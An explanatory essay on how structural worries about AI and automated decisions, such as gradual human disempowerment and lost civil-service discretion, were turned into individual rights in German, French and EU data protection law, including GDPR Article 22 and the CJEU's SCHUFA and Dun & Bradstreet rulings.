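# How structural concerns about AI become law as individual rights

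## What are structural AI concerns, and what does recasting them as individual rights mean?

A structural concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is a worry about how it changes the distribution of power, competence or decision authority in a society. No single decision or accident shows the change. For example, a tax office, a bank and a hospital may each hand some decisions to software for good reasons, without leaving anyone they deal with worse off, while the share of decisions made by humans falls year after year.

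Much of the law on automated decisions (decisions about a person that software makes, wholly or in large part) gives rights to the individual whom a decision affects. The best-known provision, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and other laws let people demand an explanation or a human review. An individual-rights reframing presents a collective or structural harm as a wrong to individuals, so that the law addresses it through rights of this kind.

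### Misuse, accident and structure

The term "structural" entered AI policy as a criticism of how analysts classified AI risks. Analysts had been dividing these risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically (such as faking a video to disrupt an election), and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on one agent whose behaviour a policy might change, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer. They proposed a structural perspective for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

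Their own example of an accident shows how much the categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident if judged by its last step, but its causes were largely structural. It is therefore more useful to ask how far structural causes contributed to an event than to treat structural events as a separate category.

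Some of the effects Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed, such as labour displacement, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy, can occur even when no one misuses AI and no system malfunctions. To address these effects, they looked to collective norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most developed argument of this type. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

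The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them doing so partly by explicit means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and the soldiers and clerks can use discretion or refuse an order. If AI does the work, the government has less reason to look after people. The explicit means weaken too, since a strike has little force when the employer can do without the strikers. Competition speeds up the shift to AI, because firms and states that keep people involved lose ground to those that do not. People cannot rely on one system to rescue another, because companies that profit from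 automation can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion.

The closest thing to evidence here is the rentier state, a government that relies more on oil or similar revenue than on taxes and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The analogy is imperfect because oil states still employ human police and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen the implicit pull of human labour absent, which also means that nobody has measured how strong its effect is.

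In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection. He argues that in scenarios of this kind every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and push back. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and who think it is still possible to intervene. But they give resistance a small part. Laws on automated decisions are a form of this resistance, so whether they work affects how likely a catastrophic slide is.

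Kulveit and colleagues group their own remedies under four heads:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation and similar signs of lost influence.
- **Limits on AI influence.** Regulators would mandate human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. Governments would tax AI revenues progressively, and cultural norms would favour human agency.
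- **Stronger human influence.** This includes faster and more representative democratic processes, requirements that people can understand AI outputs, and AI delegates that advocate for people's interests.
- **"Ecosystem alignment".** This is their name for basic research on keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines in step with human values.

They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits cost money, the cost creates an incentive to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. More striking, for present purposes, is what the list lacks. No item on it gives an affected person an entitlement to invoke. Mandated oversight comes nearest, and it binds institutions whether or not anybody complains. (The GDPR is years older than the paper, so its drafters were answering earlier versions of the worry.)

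A later restatement of the concern leaves more room for rights. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), each transfer of a decision to a machine could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. On this account, people can keep their agency without supervising every action, and the existential concern arises when they permanently lose the means of revision. A right to contest a decision is one modest means of revision.

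### Whose harm?

People can also lose influence over their own affairs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models (the systems behind chatbots), examines "situational disempowerment", in which a user may come away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. The paper treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggests that situational disempowerment could contribute to it.

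For legal purposes, the most useful way to divide AI harms is by the interest at stake. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial-recognition system biased against people of colour. Individual harm is done to an identifiable person whom the system discriminates against. Collective harm is the sum of these individual harms across the group. Societal harm is damage to an interest everybody shares, in this case living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it affects even people the system never scanned. Because that interest is distinct from the interests of the individuals, societal harm is not simply the sum of individual harms.

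Societal harm of this sort tends to appear late, build up from repeated use and be caused by many people. Smuha also gives three reasons why the people directly affected may not expose it. They may not know that anything went wrong (the knowledge gap problem). Their own loss may be too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). Or they may have consented because the arrangement suits them (the egocentrism problem).

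Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. This definition is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, because every step may be lawful, sensible and even welcome, and it is not obvious who has committed a wrong. A lawyer who wants to bring the structural concern to court has to identify a wrong.

### Four legal forms

| Form | Definition | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
| Individual right | A legal entitlement that one affected person holds and has to invoke, such as a right to an explanation | The affected person |
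| System duty | An obligation on whoever builds or uses an AI system, such as an impact assessment, that applies whether or not anyone complains | The builder, or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) |
| Collective right | An entitlement that a group or its representatives hold, such as a union's right to consultation on an algorithm | The group or its representatives |
| Outright prohibition | A ban on a use of AI, whatever safeguards come with it | The deployer, by abstaining |

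A single statute can combine individual rights with bans on certain practices. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, includes a right to an explanation on request, which the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises among the obligations of deployers. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

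### A benefits office that automates

The Swedish city of Trelleborg let software issue decisions on social benefits. The Eticas Foundation reports that the city cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3 and did not tell applicants about the automation. But applicants got faster decisions, with handling time falling from ten days to one, according to a case description hosted by the OECD. Fewer people received benefits afterwards, which could mean that more people found work or that the system refused more applicants.

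A larger, hypothetical office issues 100,000 decisions a year, with 100 caseworkers making about 1,000 each. The office hands the decisions to software and keeps ten people for exceptions. The software misreads irregular earnings and so wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year.

Under an *individual right*, the office must explain a decision to anyone who asks and have a person reconsider it. Suppose one in twenty of the wrongly refused people contests the refusal, and all of them win. Then 100 people get their money and the other 1,900 do not. The right exposes the errors that claimants notice and think worth contesting. It does not expose mistaken payments, because nobody appeals against a payment. It also does little to keep people involved in decisions, since 100 reviews are a tenth of what one caseworker used to do in a year. The office might correct the software after the first successful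 appeal, which would help all 2,000, but the right alone does not require it to.

A *system duty* would make the office check its system before anybody complains. For example, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system, a class that includes AI for judging eligibility for public benefits. The office would also have to report the results to a supervisory authority. The obligation binds from 2 December 2027, and the European Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for the assessment until mid-January (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, November 2026). A competent assessment that included a test on past cases could expose the earnings error for all 2,000 people at once. It would not have to record that 90 caseworkers are leaving, because the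 loss of their jobs and knowledge is not in itself a breach of any claimant's rights. To cover that loss, the law might instead require the office to publish the share of decisions that people make, or to keep enough trained staff to run the service without the software.

With a *collective right*, the caseworkers' union or a claimants' association could insist on information and consultation before the switch. The union would see the staffing loss at once, since its members are the staff. An association that hears from many claimants might notice that the refusals cluster among people with irregular earnings, which no one could see from a single file. But the outcome depends heavily on what the representatives want. A union may accept good severance terms and drop the question of who will still understand benefits law in ten years, and many claimants have no association to represent them.

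An *outright prohibition* might forbid software to issue refusals. If 30,000 of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, the office needs about 30 caseworkers for them, however good the software is. Enforcement is simple in principle, because an inspector only has to establish who or what made the decision. But the inspector doesn't learn whether the decisions are right, and may miss a caseworker who signs whatever the software recommends. The ban also makes applicants whom the software would have refused wait longer for their answer.

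If the supplier repairs the earnings error and all 100,000 decisions are correct, no claimant has anything to contest, and an assessment that looks for errors finds none. The structural concern is as strong as before. In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) describes how discretion that trained civil servants exercised case by case now belongs to the few people who design the system, who exercise it centrally and in advance. Even a well-meant system leaves behind an infrastructure that a worse government could use. Such a government could make a rule cruel by changing a setting, and the 90 people who might have objected would be gone. Civil servants have also used their discretion arbitrarily, and Smuha notes that governments often automate to prevent this. It is therefore not obvious that losing human discretion is worse overall, but an individual right gives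 nobody occasion to examine the loss.

### Two claims

People who discuss these laws often confuse two claims that need different evidence. The causal claim is that these measures passed because they took the form of individual rights. On this view, legislators who would have rejected a limit on automation itself could agree to give citizens a right against a machine's mistakes. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the California Law Review, offers some surface support. It finds it remarkable that politically polarised American states and a divided Congress settled on roughly the same model for privacy law, which combines individual rights with compliance structures inside companies. But proposals share this model as well as enacted laws, so the model cannot by itself explain why some bills passed. Legislators also copy each other, which could explain the similarity.

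The evaluative claim, about what happens afterwards, has two opposed versions. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, in the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), argues that the structural aim is lost because "atomistic, post hoc" assertions of individual control cannot discipline processes that operate at scale or reshape earlier design choices. The opposite view is that the aim can survive, because a claim by a few people sometimes changes the rules for everyone. Smuha, despite her doubts, cites the Dutch *Urgenda* climate case of 2019 as an example of individual human rights serving a societal end. In the benefits office, the aim survives if the 100 appeals change how the software treats everybody, or lead the office to keep enough people who can still decide a case, but not if the office pays the 100 and otherwise continues as before.

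## How did early worries about computers and state power become rights of the person?

The parliament of Hesse, a state in what was then West Germany, passed the world's first general data protection law on 7 October 1970. The debate beforehand was about citizens' privacy, but also about whether computers would give the executive so much more information than parliament that parliament could no longer hold its own. The worry about privacy has since produced rights that people can invoke across the European Union, while the structural worry about parliament is barely reflected in the law. The other main source of today's rights is a 1978 French ban on certain uses of machine-made profiles, which also became a right on its way into European law.

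### A commissioner to watch the balance of power

Hesse moved early to central computing. In December 1969 its parliament set up a state computing centre and a network of municipal ones, and by the end of 1971 the state administration ran 157 tasks wholly by computer and another 87 in part. The state data protection office's history in *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2023) records two fears from those years: that outsiders would access citizens' data, and that the executive would gain an ever larger information advantage over the legislature.

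The act responded to both. The new Hessian data protection commissioner's first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), reprints it in full. Section 10(2) required the commissioner to observe how machine processing affected the working methods and decision-making powers of public bodies, and in particular whether it led to "a shift in the separation of powers" between the state's constitutional organs, between the organs of local government, or between the state and its municipalities. He could then propose measures to prevent the shift.

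Like a system duty, this duty applied without a complaint, but it bound a watchdog rather than the offices that ran the computers. Other sections gave rights to collective bodies. Parliament, its party groups and the municipal councils could demand information from the stored data, as long as it identified no individual, and could have the commissioner investigate if an office answered badly. Individuals got less. They could have wrong data corrected and could turn to the commissioner if they thought data processing had violated their rights, but the act gave them no right to see their own files.

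The commissioner worried that government planning with computers could weaken parliament. A government with better data and models could fit its plans so closely to social and economic conditions that members of parliament would struggle to criticise them or offer alternatives. If the plans also depended on each other, every amendment would seem to disrupt them in ways nobody could foresee, and parliament might be cast as a troublemaker. He admitted that a planning system that laid open its aims might instead enrich political debate. Automating routine work such as pensions or tax bills did not trouble him, because he regarded it as applying the law and thought a program had no more effect on the law's content than the guidelines ministries had always issued.

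This is a narrower concern than gradual disempowerment. In the commissioner's view, a benefits office that hands its routine decisions to software does not change the balance of power, but Smuha's worry about discretion passing from civil servants to system designers starts with such offices. The commissioner's remedy, however, was more ambitious than most later ones. He wanted parliament to share the government's planning systems, to have a say while they were being designed, and to use them in confidence, so that ministers could not watch the opposition test its alternatives.

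In practice the duty was weak at first. The commissioner could ask questions and make proposals, but he could not give orders. Critics said this would make him ineffective. He replied that a commissioner who could give orders would have to answer to a ministry and so become part of the apparatus he was supposed to check. The budget gave him one official and one typist, at a time when the state expected to spend about 80 million marks a year on data processing. He borrowed two more staff from other departments and asked for a proper office. There was also little to observe yet, because the computing centre had only just presented its first concept for a planning system. The commissioner's second report, printed by the state parliament (Hessischer Landtag, 1973), lists "no new developments" under the separation of powers.

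At first, neither the structural duty nor the individual provisions had much effect. During the first reporting period, no citizen turned to the commissioner, and he knew of no one who had sued to undo unlawful access to their data. Parliament did not use its power to order an inquiry either. The commissioner attributed citizens' silence to the lack of a right to see their files, which meant they would discover an error only by chance. He suggested letting people see their data.

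### What other states copied

The duty to watch the separation of powers did not spread widely. By 1972 three other German states had data protection bills before their parliaments, and the commissioner compared them with his own act. Only North Rhine-Westphalia's bill kept the duty, alongside a right of access and yearly notices to everyone on file. Hamburg's bill left it out. The bill in Rhineland-Palatinate would have given people access to their data and confined the supervisory committee to protecting the person. Bavaria had no general data protection act but gave its parliament access to some stored data, so the idea of an informed parliament spread a little further than the duty.

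Three bills are limited evidence, but they suggest that a right of individual access was easier to copy than a duty to watch the constitutional balance. A right to see one's file makes sense wherever there are files, while the duty requires a legislature that thinks it is losing power and a watchdog with some idea of what to look for. The individual form did not necessarily help bills pass, however. The political scientist Priscilla Regan argues from the history of the US Congress that it held privacy law back.

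In Hesse, the two aims at first expanded together. The second act, the Hessischer Landtag's *Hessisches Datenschutzgesetz* (1978), gave people rights to see, correct, block and delete their data, and to receive compensation of up to 250,000 marks for unlawful processing. It also made the structural aim one of its two stated purposes, which were to protect citizens from the misuse of their data and to preserve the constitutional structure of the state from change through automated processing. The act kept the monitoring duty and slightly strengthened its wording, saying that the commissioner "should" propose countermeasures where the 1970 act had said "can". This suggests that individual rights need not crowd out structural duties.

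By the early 1980s, officials were pressing for a narrower reading of the law. They used the word "misuse", which came from the federal data protection act of 1977, to argue that data protection had only ever been meant to stop abuses. In the *Elfter Tätigkeitsbericht* (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, January 1983), the commissioner objected that this got the history wrong. He wrote that the Hessian law had had two aims from the start, one of which was to stop anyone from monopolising information, and he cited the monitoring duty as proof.

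### The census judgment

Eleven months later the Federal Constitutional Court gave German data protection a new foundation. The government had planned a national census for the spring of 1983, and opponents called for a boycott and filed constitutional complaints. A person can bring such a complaint only by asserting that public authority has violated their own fundamental rights, so nobody could have used one to ask the court to rule that the executive was gaining power relative to parliament.

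On 15 December 1983 the court upheld much of the census but struck down rules on passing the data to other authorities. It recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which it derived from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. Der Hessische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit summarises this as each person's right to decide in principle who may process which data about them and for what purpose. The state can restrict the right only through a statute that makes the conditions and extent of the restriction clear to citizens.

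The court gave the right to the individual, but its reasons were partly collective. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' group, and that this damages a democracy that depends on their taking part. According to Frohman, in *The Politics of Personal Information*, West German theorists of the 1970s and 1980s had already moved beyond a purely individualist idea of privacy and treated it as a way to contest the social power that shapes who gets information about whom.

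This step gave constitutional rank to a right that had come from ordinary statutes, and the federation and every state had to revise their laws. The individual right also produced something close to a system duty, because the requirement of a clear statute binds the administration in general, including in its dealings with people who will never complain.

The loss was that the right guards a person against the state but leaves the division of power within the state to other rules. Parliament's role also changed, from the weaker body that data protection was supposed to help in 1970 to the body that could authorise an intrusion by passing a law after 1983. Burkert, in *Changing Patterns*, a lecture on reforming data protection, argues that parliaments have used this power so freely, especially in security legislation after 2001, that they have become the main source of restrictions on data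 protection. Constitutional courts can stop them, but he says the courts are slow and costly to reach, and compares them to emergency brakes, which cannot replace ordinary ones.

### What became of the Hessian duty

Hesse was the first state to respond to the judgment, with a third act in November 1986. According to the office's history, the act aimed to protect individuals' right to decide about the disclosure of their data. The history mentions the monitoring duty only in the past tense, in connection with the 1970 act, and gives no repeal date. This does not show that the judgment or the 1986 act abolished the duty. There is better evidence that the duty lost importance than that it formally ended.

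The current act, which dates from 2018 and adapts Hessian law to the GDPR, gives some idea of how much has changed. It opens with its scope, whereas the 1978 act opened with its two purposes. The commissioner's first task is to supervise the application of data protection law. The commissioner still advises parliament, but about measures to protect the rights and freedoms of natural persons. Also in 2018, Hesse added informational self-determination to its constitution after a referendum.

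Burkert gives two reasons why the structural elements faded. The 1970 act barred offices from viewing data outside their own responsibilities, an arrangement later known as the informational separation of powers. This survived as the principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation may use personal data only for a stated purpose, but he thinks the principle has lost its meaning as purposes are described ever more broadly. Parliament's access to government computers, he argues, became less urgent because technology and organisation changed. In 1970 a few central machines held the data, so a legislature that wanted to keep up at least knew where to seek access.

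In a 1997 essay, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of information law, placed this technical change within a broader history of European data protection, which he divided into four generations of laws. The first, which included Hesse's law, regulated the machines through licences, registers and special supervisors for a small number of large data banks. When smaller computers spread to thousands of offices and firms, no authority could oversee them all, and a second generation gave citizens rights to defend themselves. The third began with the census judgment and aimed to let people take part in decisions about their data at every stage. But most people were unwilling to bear the cost and trouble of enforcing such rights, so a fourth generation, which includes the European directive of 1995, tried to strengthen their position and made some protections impossible to waive.

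The account explains persuasively why licensing gave way, since inspecting each new computer had become impractical. It explains the fate of the Hessian duty less well. The commissioner could watch whether parliament was losing influence without a list of every computer, and the 1978 act kept the duty when it added second-generation rights. A simpler explanation is that no one had a strong reason to press for the duty to be carried out. A citizen refused access to a file has a grievance and, after 1983, a constitutional right. If the commissioner neglected to study the balance of power, only parliament had a reason to object, and its majority normally supports the government that benefits.

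### From a French ban to a European right

France limited the use of automated processing in decisions about people. Its law of 6 January 1978 followed a 1974 scandal over a government project to link official files through a single personal number. Under Article 2, no court decision involving an assessment of human conduct could rest on automated processing that gives a definition of the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their only basis.

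Both rules were limits on institutions. A judge who relied on a machine-made profile broke the law even if the defendant had no objection, or would have done worse before a human. Article 3 of the French law separately gave individuals the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. In *Minding the machine*, a careful early analysis of the European provision, Bygrave (2000) traces the provision's roots to these two articles.

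The European Commission took up the French wording in its 1990 draft of a data protection directive but left out court decisions, perhaps because the Community had little authority over national courts. Where the French text set a rule for administrative and private decisions, the draft required member states to grant the person a right not to be subject to such decisions.

| Text | Form | Decisions covered | Role denied to automated processing |
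|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, Article 2, courts | Ban | Court decisions that assess human conduct | Any basis in a machine-made profile |
| French law of 1978, Article 2, others | Ban | Administrative and private decisions that assess human conduct | Sole basis |
| Commission draft of 1990 | Right | Administrative and private decisions that assess the person's conduct | Sole basis |
| Directive of 1995, Article 15 | Right | Decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects | Sole basis, where the processing serves to evaluate personal aspects |
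| GDPR of 2016, Article 22 | Right | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole basis, with or without profiling |

The Commission's reasons, which Bygrave quotes, still contained a good deal of the structural worry. In the 1990 draft, it warned that "powerful public and private institutions" would use extensive profiles and so deprive people of influence over decisions. But it described the interest at stake as that of the data subject (the person whom the data concern) in taking part in decisions important to him. The Commission also worried that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

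The resulting rule addresses that last fear poorly. An official who abdicates responsibility still signs the decision, but the right applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Bygrave tries to close this gap by reading "solely" in a relative way, so that a decision counts as automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes official, whoever signs it. This covers pure rubber-stamping, but not the official who looks at each case and nearly always defers to the machine, even though that seems to be the person the Commission had in mind.

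The change from a ban to a right also left each person to decide whether to use it. Article 15 of the 1995 directive required member states only to give people the right, so, as Bygrave points out, fully automated decisions could go ahead as long as they met the law's other requirements and nobody objected. States could enact a prohibition instead, but not an absolute one, because the directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Someone who objected could make the organisation critically review the criteria behind the decision, but could not make it change them.

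A person may also see no reason to object. Bygrave imagines a bank's automated service offering a loan on terms that look favourable, when a program that considered the applicant's full circumstances would have offered better ones. The customer is content and does not object, so the fault stays in the system. A French-style ban would have applied whether or not the customer objected, but only if the loan decision involved an assessment of conduct.

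Despite these losses, the directive brought some gains, most obviously in geographical reach. It obliged every member state to adopt such a provision, which very few countries had before. The European text also covered more kinds of decision than the French law, because it was not limited to decisions that assessed a person's conduct. It applied to companies, which the Hessian act could not cover because a single German state lacked the power to regulate them. Bygrave expected the provision to have its greatest effect on companies, because citizens in many countries could already appeal against government decisions.

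A companion provision, Article 12 of the directive, let people learn the logic involved in automated decisions about them. Bygrave reasons that an organisation can meet such a request only if its own staff understand that logic and have documented it, including the categories of data and the role of each. The right therefore gave organisations a reason to keep their systems intelligible before anybody asked, and to that extent it worked against the abdication the Commission feared.

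The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the rule as a right and strengthened it. Article 22 applies directly in every member state. Where an organisation may automate a decision because a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Regulators can fine a company up to four per cent of its worldwide turnover for infringements, a far heavier penalty than any available to the Hessian commissioner of 1970. But the GDPR also added the exception for consent, which moved the rule further from the French original. People can now agree to a practice that Article 2 of the French law prohibited regardless of consent.

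The older form, a limit on institutions, survives in some laws. France still bars its courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated evaluation of personality. On the day they adopted the GDPR, the European Parliament and the Council also adopted a directive on data processing by police and prosecutors. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them with safeguards. The same legislators could therefore write the rule as a limit on institutions, but in the GDPR they wrote it as a right. The EU's Court of Justice has since read that right, in Article 22, as a prohibition in principle that applies even if no one invokes it.

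## What do the enacted rights give a person?

When software refuses someone a loan in the European Union, that person can usually learn why, put their side to a member of staff and ask for a fresh decision. They cannot demand the loan, and they lose some of these rights if a member of staff took a real part in the refusal. Most of the law is in Article 22 of the GDPR and in Articles 13 to 15, which cover the information a person is entitled to. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for a wider range of decisions, but this right depends on rules that do not apply until December 2027. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but since February 2026 it has let organisations automate most decisions if they provide safeguards.

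Suppose Ines, a self-employed decorator, applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software fetches her score from a credit agency, finds it below the bank's minimum and refuses her within seconds. Her income is sufficient but irregular. The agency's file also lists a phone bill as unpaid, although she paid it years ago.

### Notice and access

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to give Ines certain information whether or not she asks. Article 13 covers data she supplies herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the agency's file. If the controller makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must tell her so, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for her. The bank owes these transparency duties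 to every applicant, including those who get their loan.

The bank has to give Ines the Article 13 information when it collects her data, before it has made any decision, so it can only describe the system in general terms. Once the bank has refused her, she can use Article 15, the right of access, to obtain a copy of her data and, under Article 15(1)(h), information about the logic of an automated decision. The bank normally has a month to answer and cannot charge her.

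She can see her data no matter how the bank made its decision, so she would discover the phone bill even if a loan officer had refused her. Her right to know the logic behind the decision is narrower, because the GDPR guarantees it only for decisions that fall under Article 22.

### Which refusals count

Article 22 covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The court split the rule into three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

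The refusal of Ines's loan easily counts as a significant effect, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, along with online recruitment without human intervention. Smaller effects are harder to judge because the GDPR does not define "similarly significantly". In a later case about the refusal of a phone contract costing €10 a month, the CJEU applied these rules without discussing whether the effect was serious enough, which suggests that the threshold is not very high. But if the bank had lent Ines the money at a slightly worse rate, the effect might well have fallen below it. Because the test applies to each person separately, a pricing system that costs a million borrowers €20 each a year may not significantly affect any of them, even though it costs them €20 million in total.

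The word "solely" excludes more. Consider three ways in which the bank might refuse her:

- The software refuses her and nobody looks at the file. Article 22 applies.
- A loan officer opens the file, sees that the score is too low and clicks "refuse", as the bank's instructions require. Article 22 very probably still applies. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data.
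- A loan officer reads her bank statements, phones her about the irregular income, takes the score into account and refuses. The bank's decision falls outside Article 22, even if the score tipped the balance.

A bank can therefore avoid Article 22 by having people make the decisions. This is arguably a strength of the rule for anyone worried about the loss of human judgement, because it gives the bank a reason to keep loan officers. But the reason is weak, because the bank can instead keep the automation and rely on an exception, and the law does not specify how much human judgement is enough.

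### SCHUFA and the outsourced score

Companies could also avoid Article 22 by having one produce a score and another make the decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

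In October 2018 OQ complained to the Hessian data protection commissioner, whose office was once responsible for monitoring the balance of power between parliament and the executive. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law that could leave OQ with no explanation of the score from either SCHUFA or the lender. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA had not made one and did not have to explain its logic. The lender might have to explain, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

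In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The court's reasoning should also apply to other firms that sell scores, such as those that rate tenants or job applicants, if their customers rely on the scores as heavily. But the court did not say how strong the reliance must be. An agency could argue that its customers treat the score as one factor among several, and it may not know how they use it.

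The ruling still allows credit scoring of this kind, but only under the exceptions in Article 22. As the law firm Heuking notes in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), it left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided a suitable exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

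The CJEU also held that courts must fully review the commissioner's decision on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they could check only whether the commissioner had dealt with the complaint properly. Complaining to the authority is free, so it is the obvious first step for someone like Ines. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can ask a court to review the substance.

### A prohibition with rights inside it

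The CJEU also said in SCHUFA that Article 22 "lays down a prohibition in principle", so the bank needs a legal ground before it runs any application through the software. If the article were a right that people had to invoke, the bank could automate its refusals until somebody objected.

This brings the rule closer to the French ban of 1978. A regulator can act against a bank without waiting for a complaint, and applicants who don't complain benefit too. To that extent, Article 22 works as a system duty, although it is worded as an individual right.

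Despite the prohibition, the bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A bank with thousands of online applicants will probably say that it cannot offer quick loans without automation, though it is debatable whether that makes automation necessary or merely convenient. Consent is simpler to obtain, but the GDPR requires it to be freely given, which is doubtful if the bank will not consider anyone who refuses. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, for which the bank needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

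If an exception applies, Ines is left with the rights in Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision, and she has to invoke them herself. The article guarantees these rights only when the exception is based on a contract or consent, but in SCHUFA the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

The prohibition determines whether the bank may use the system, while the individual rights apply to the people it refuses. The prohibition could limit automation across a whole industry, but its exceptions are so wide that a bank will often only have to choose and document a legal ground.

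### What counts as an explanation

Ines needs to know why the bank refused her before she can contest the decision. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Lawyers argued for years over whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant reasons or a general description. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the phone contract.

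The judgment concerned a woman called CK. A mobile operator had refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

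The 2019 decision became final, but the agency gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had the task of enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who thought that she needed all of the following:

- the personal data that went into the assessment
- the mathematical formula
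- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value

To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and the result it reached, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this requirement, and a company cannot refuse because its system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their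 data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent to CK.

For Ines, a good answer might be that her score was 40 points too low, that the unpaid bill lowered it by 60 points and that a regular income would have raised it by 25. This would be more useful to her than a formula, because she would see at once that she should get the bill corrected. But she could not tell whether the agency marks down self-employed people more than their repayment record justifies. She would need to compare many people's scores to find that out, and an explanation of her own score does not include them.

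The ruling gives companies less control over trade secrets than Dun & Bradstreet wanted. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The applicant may still get only part of the information, but the procedure lets an authority examine how a system works when the company would rather keep that secret, which could matter to people other than the applicant.

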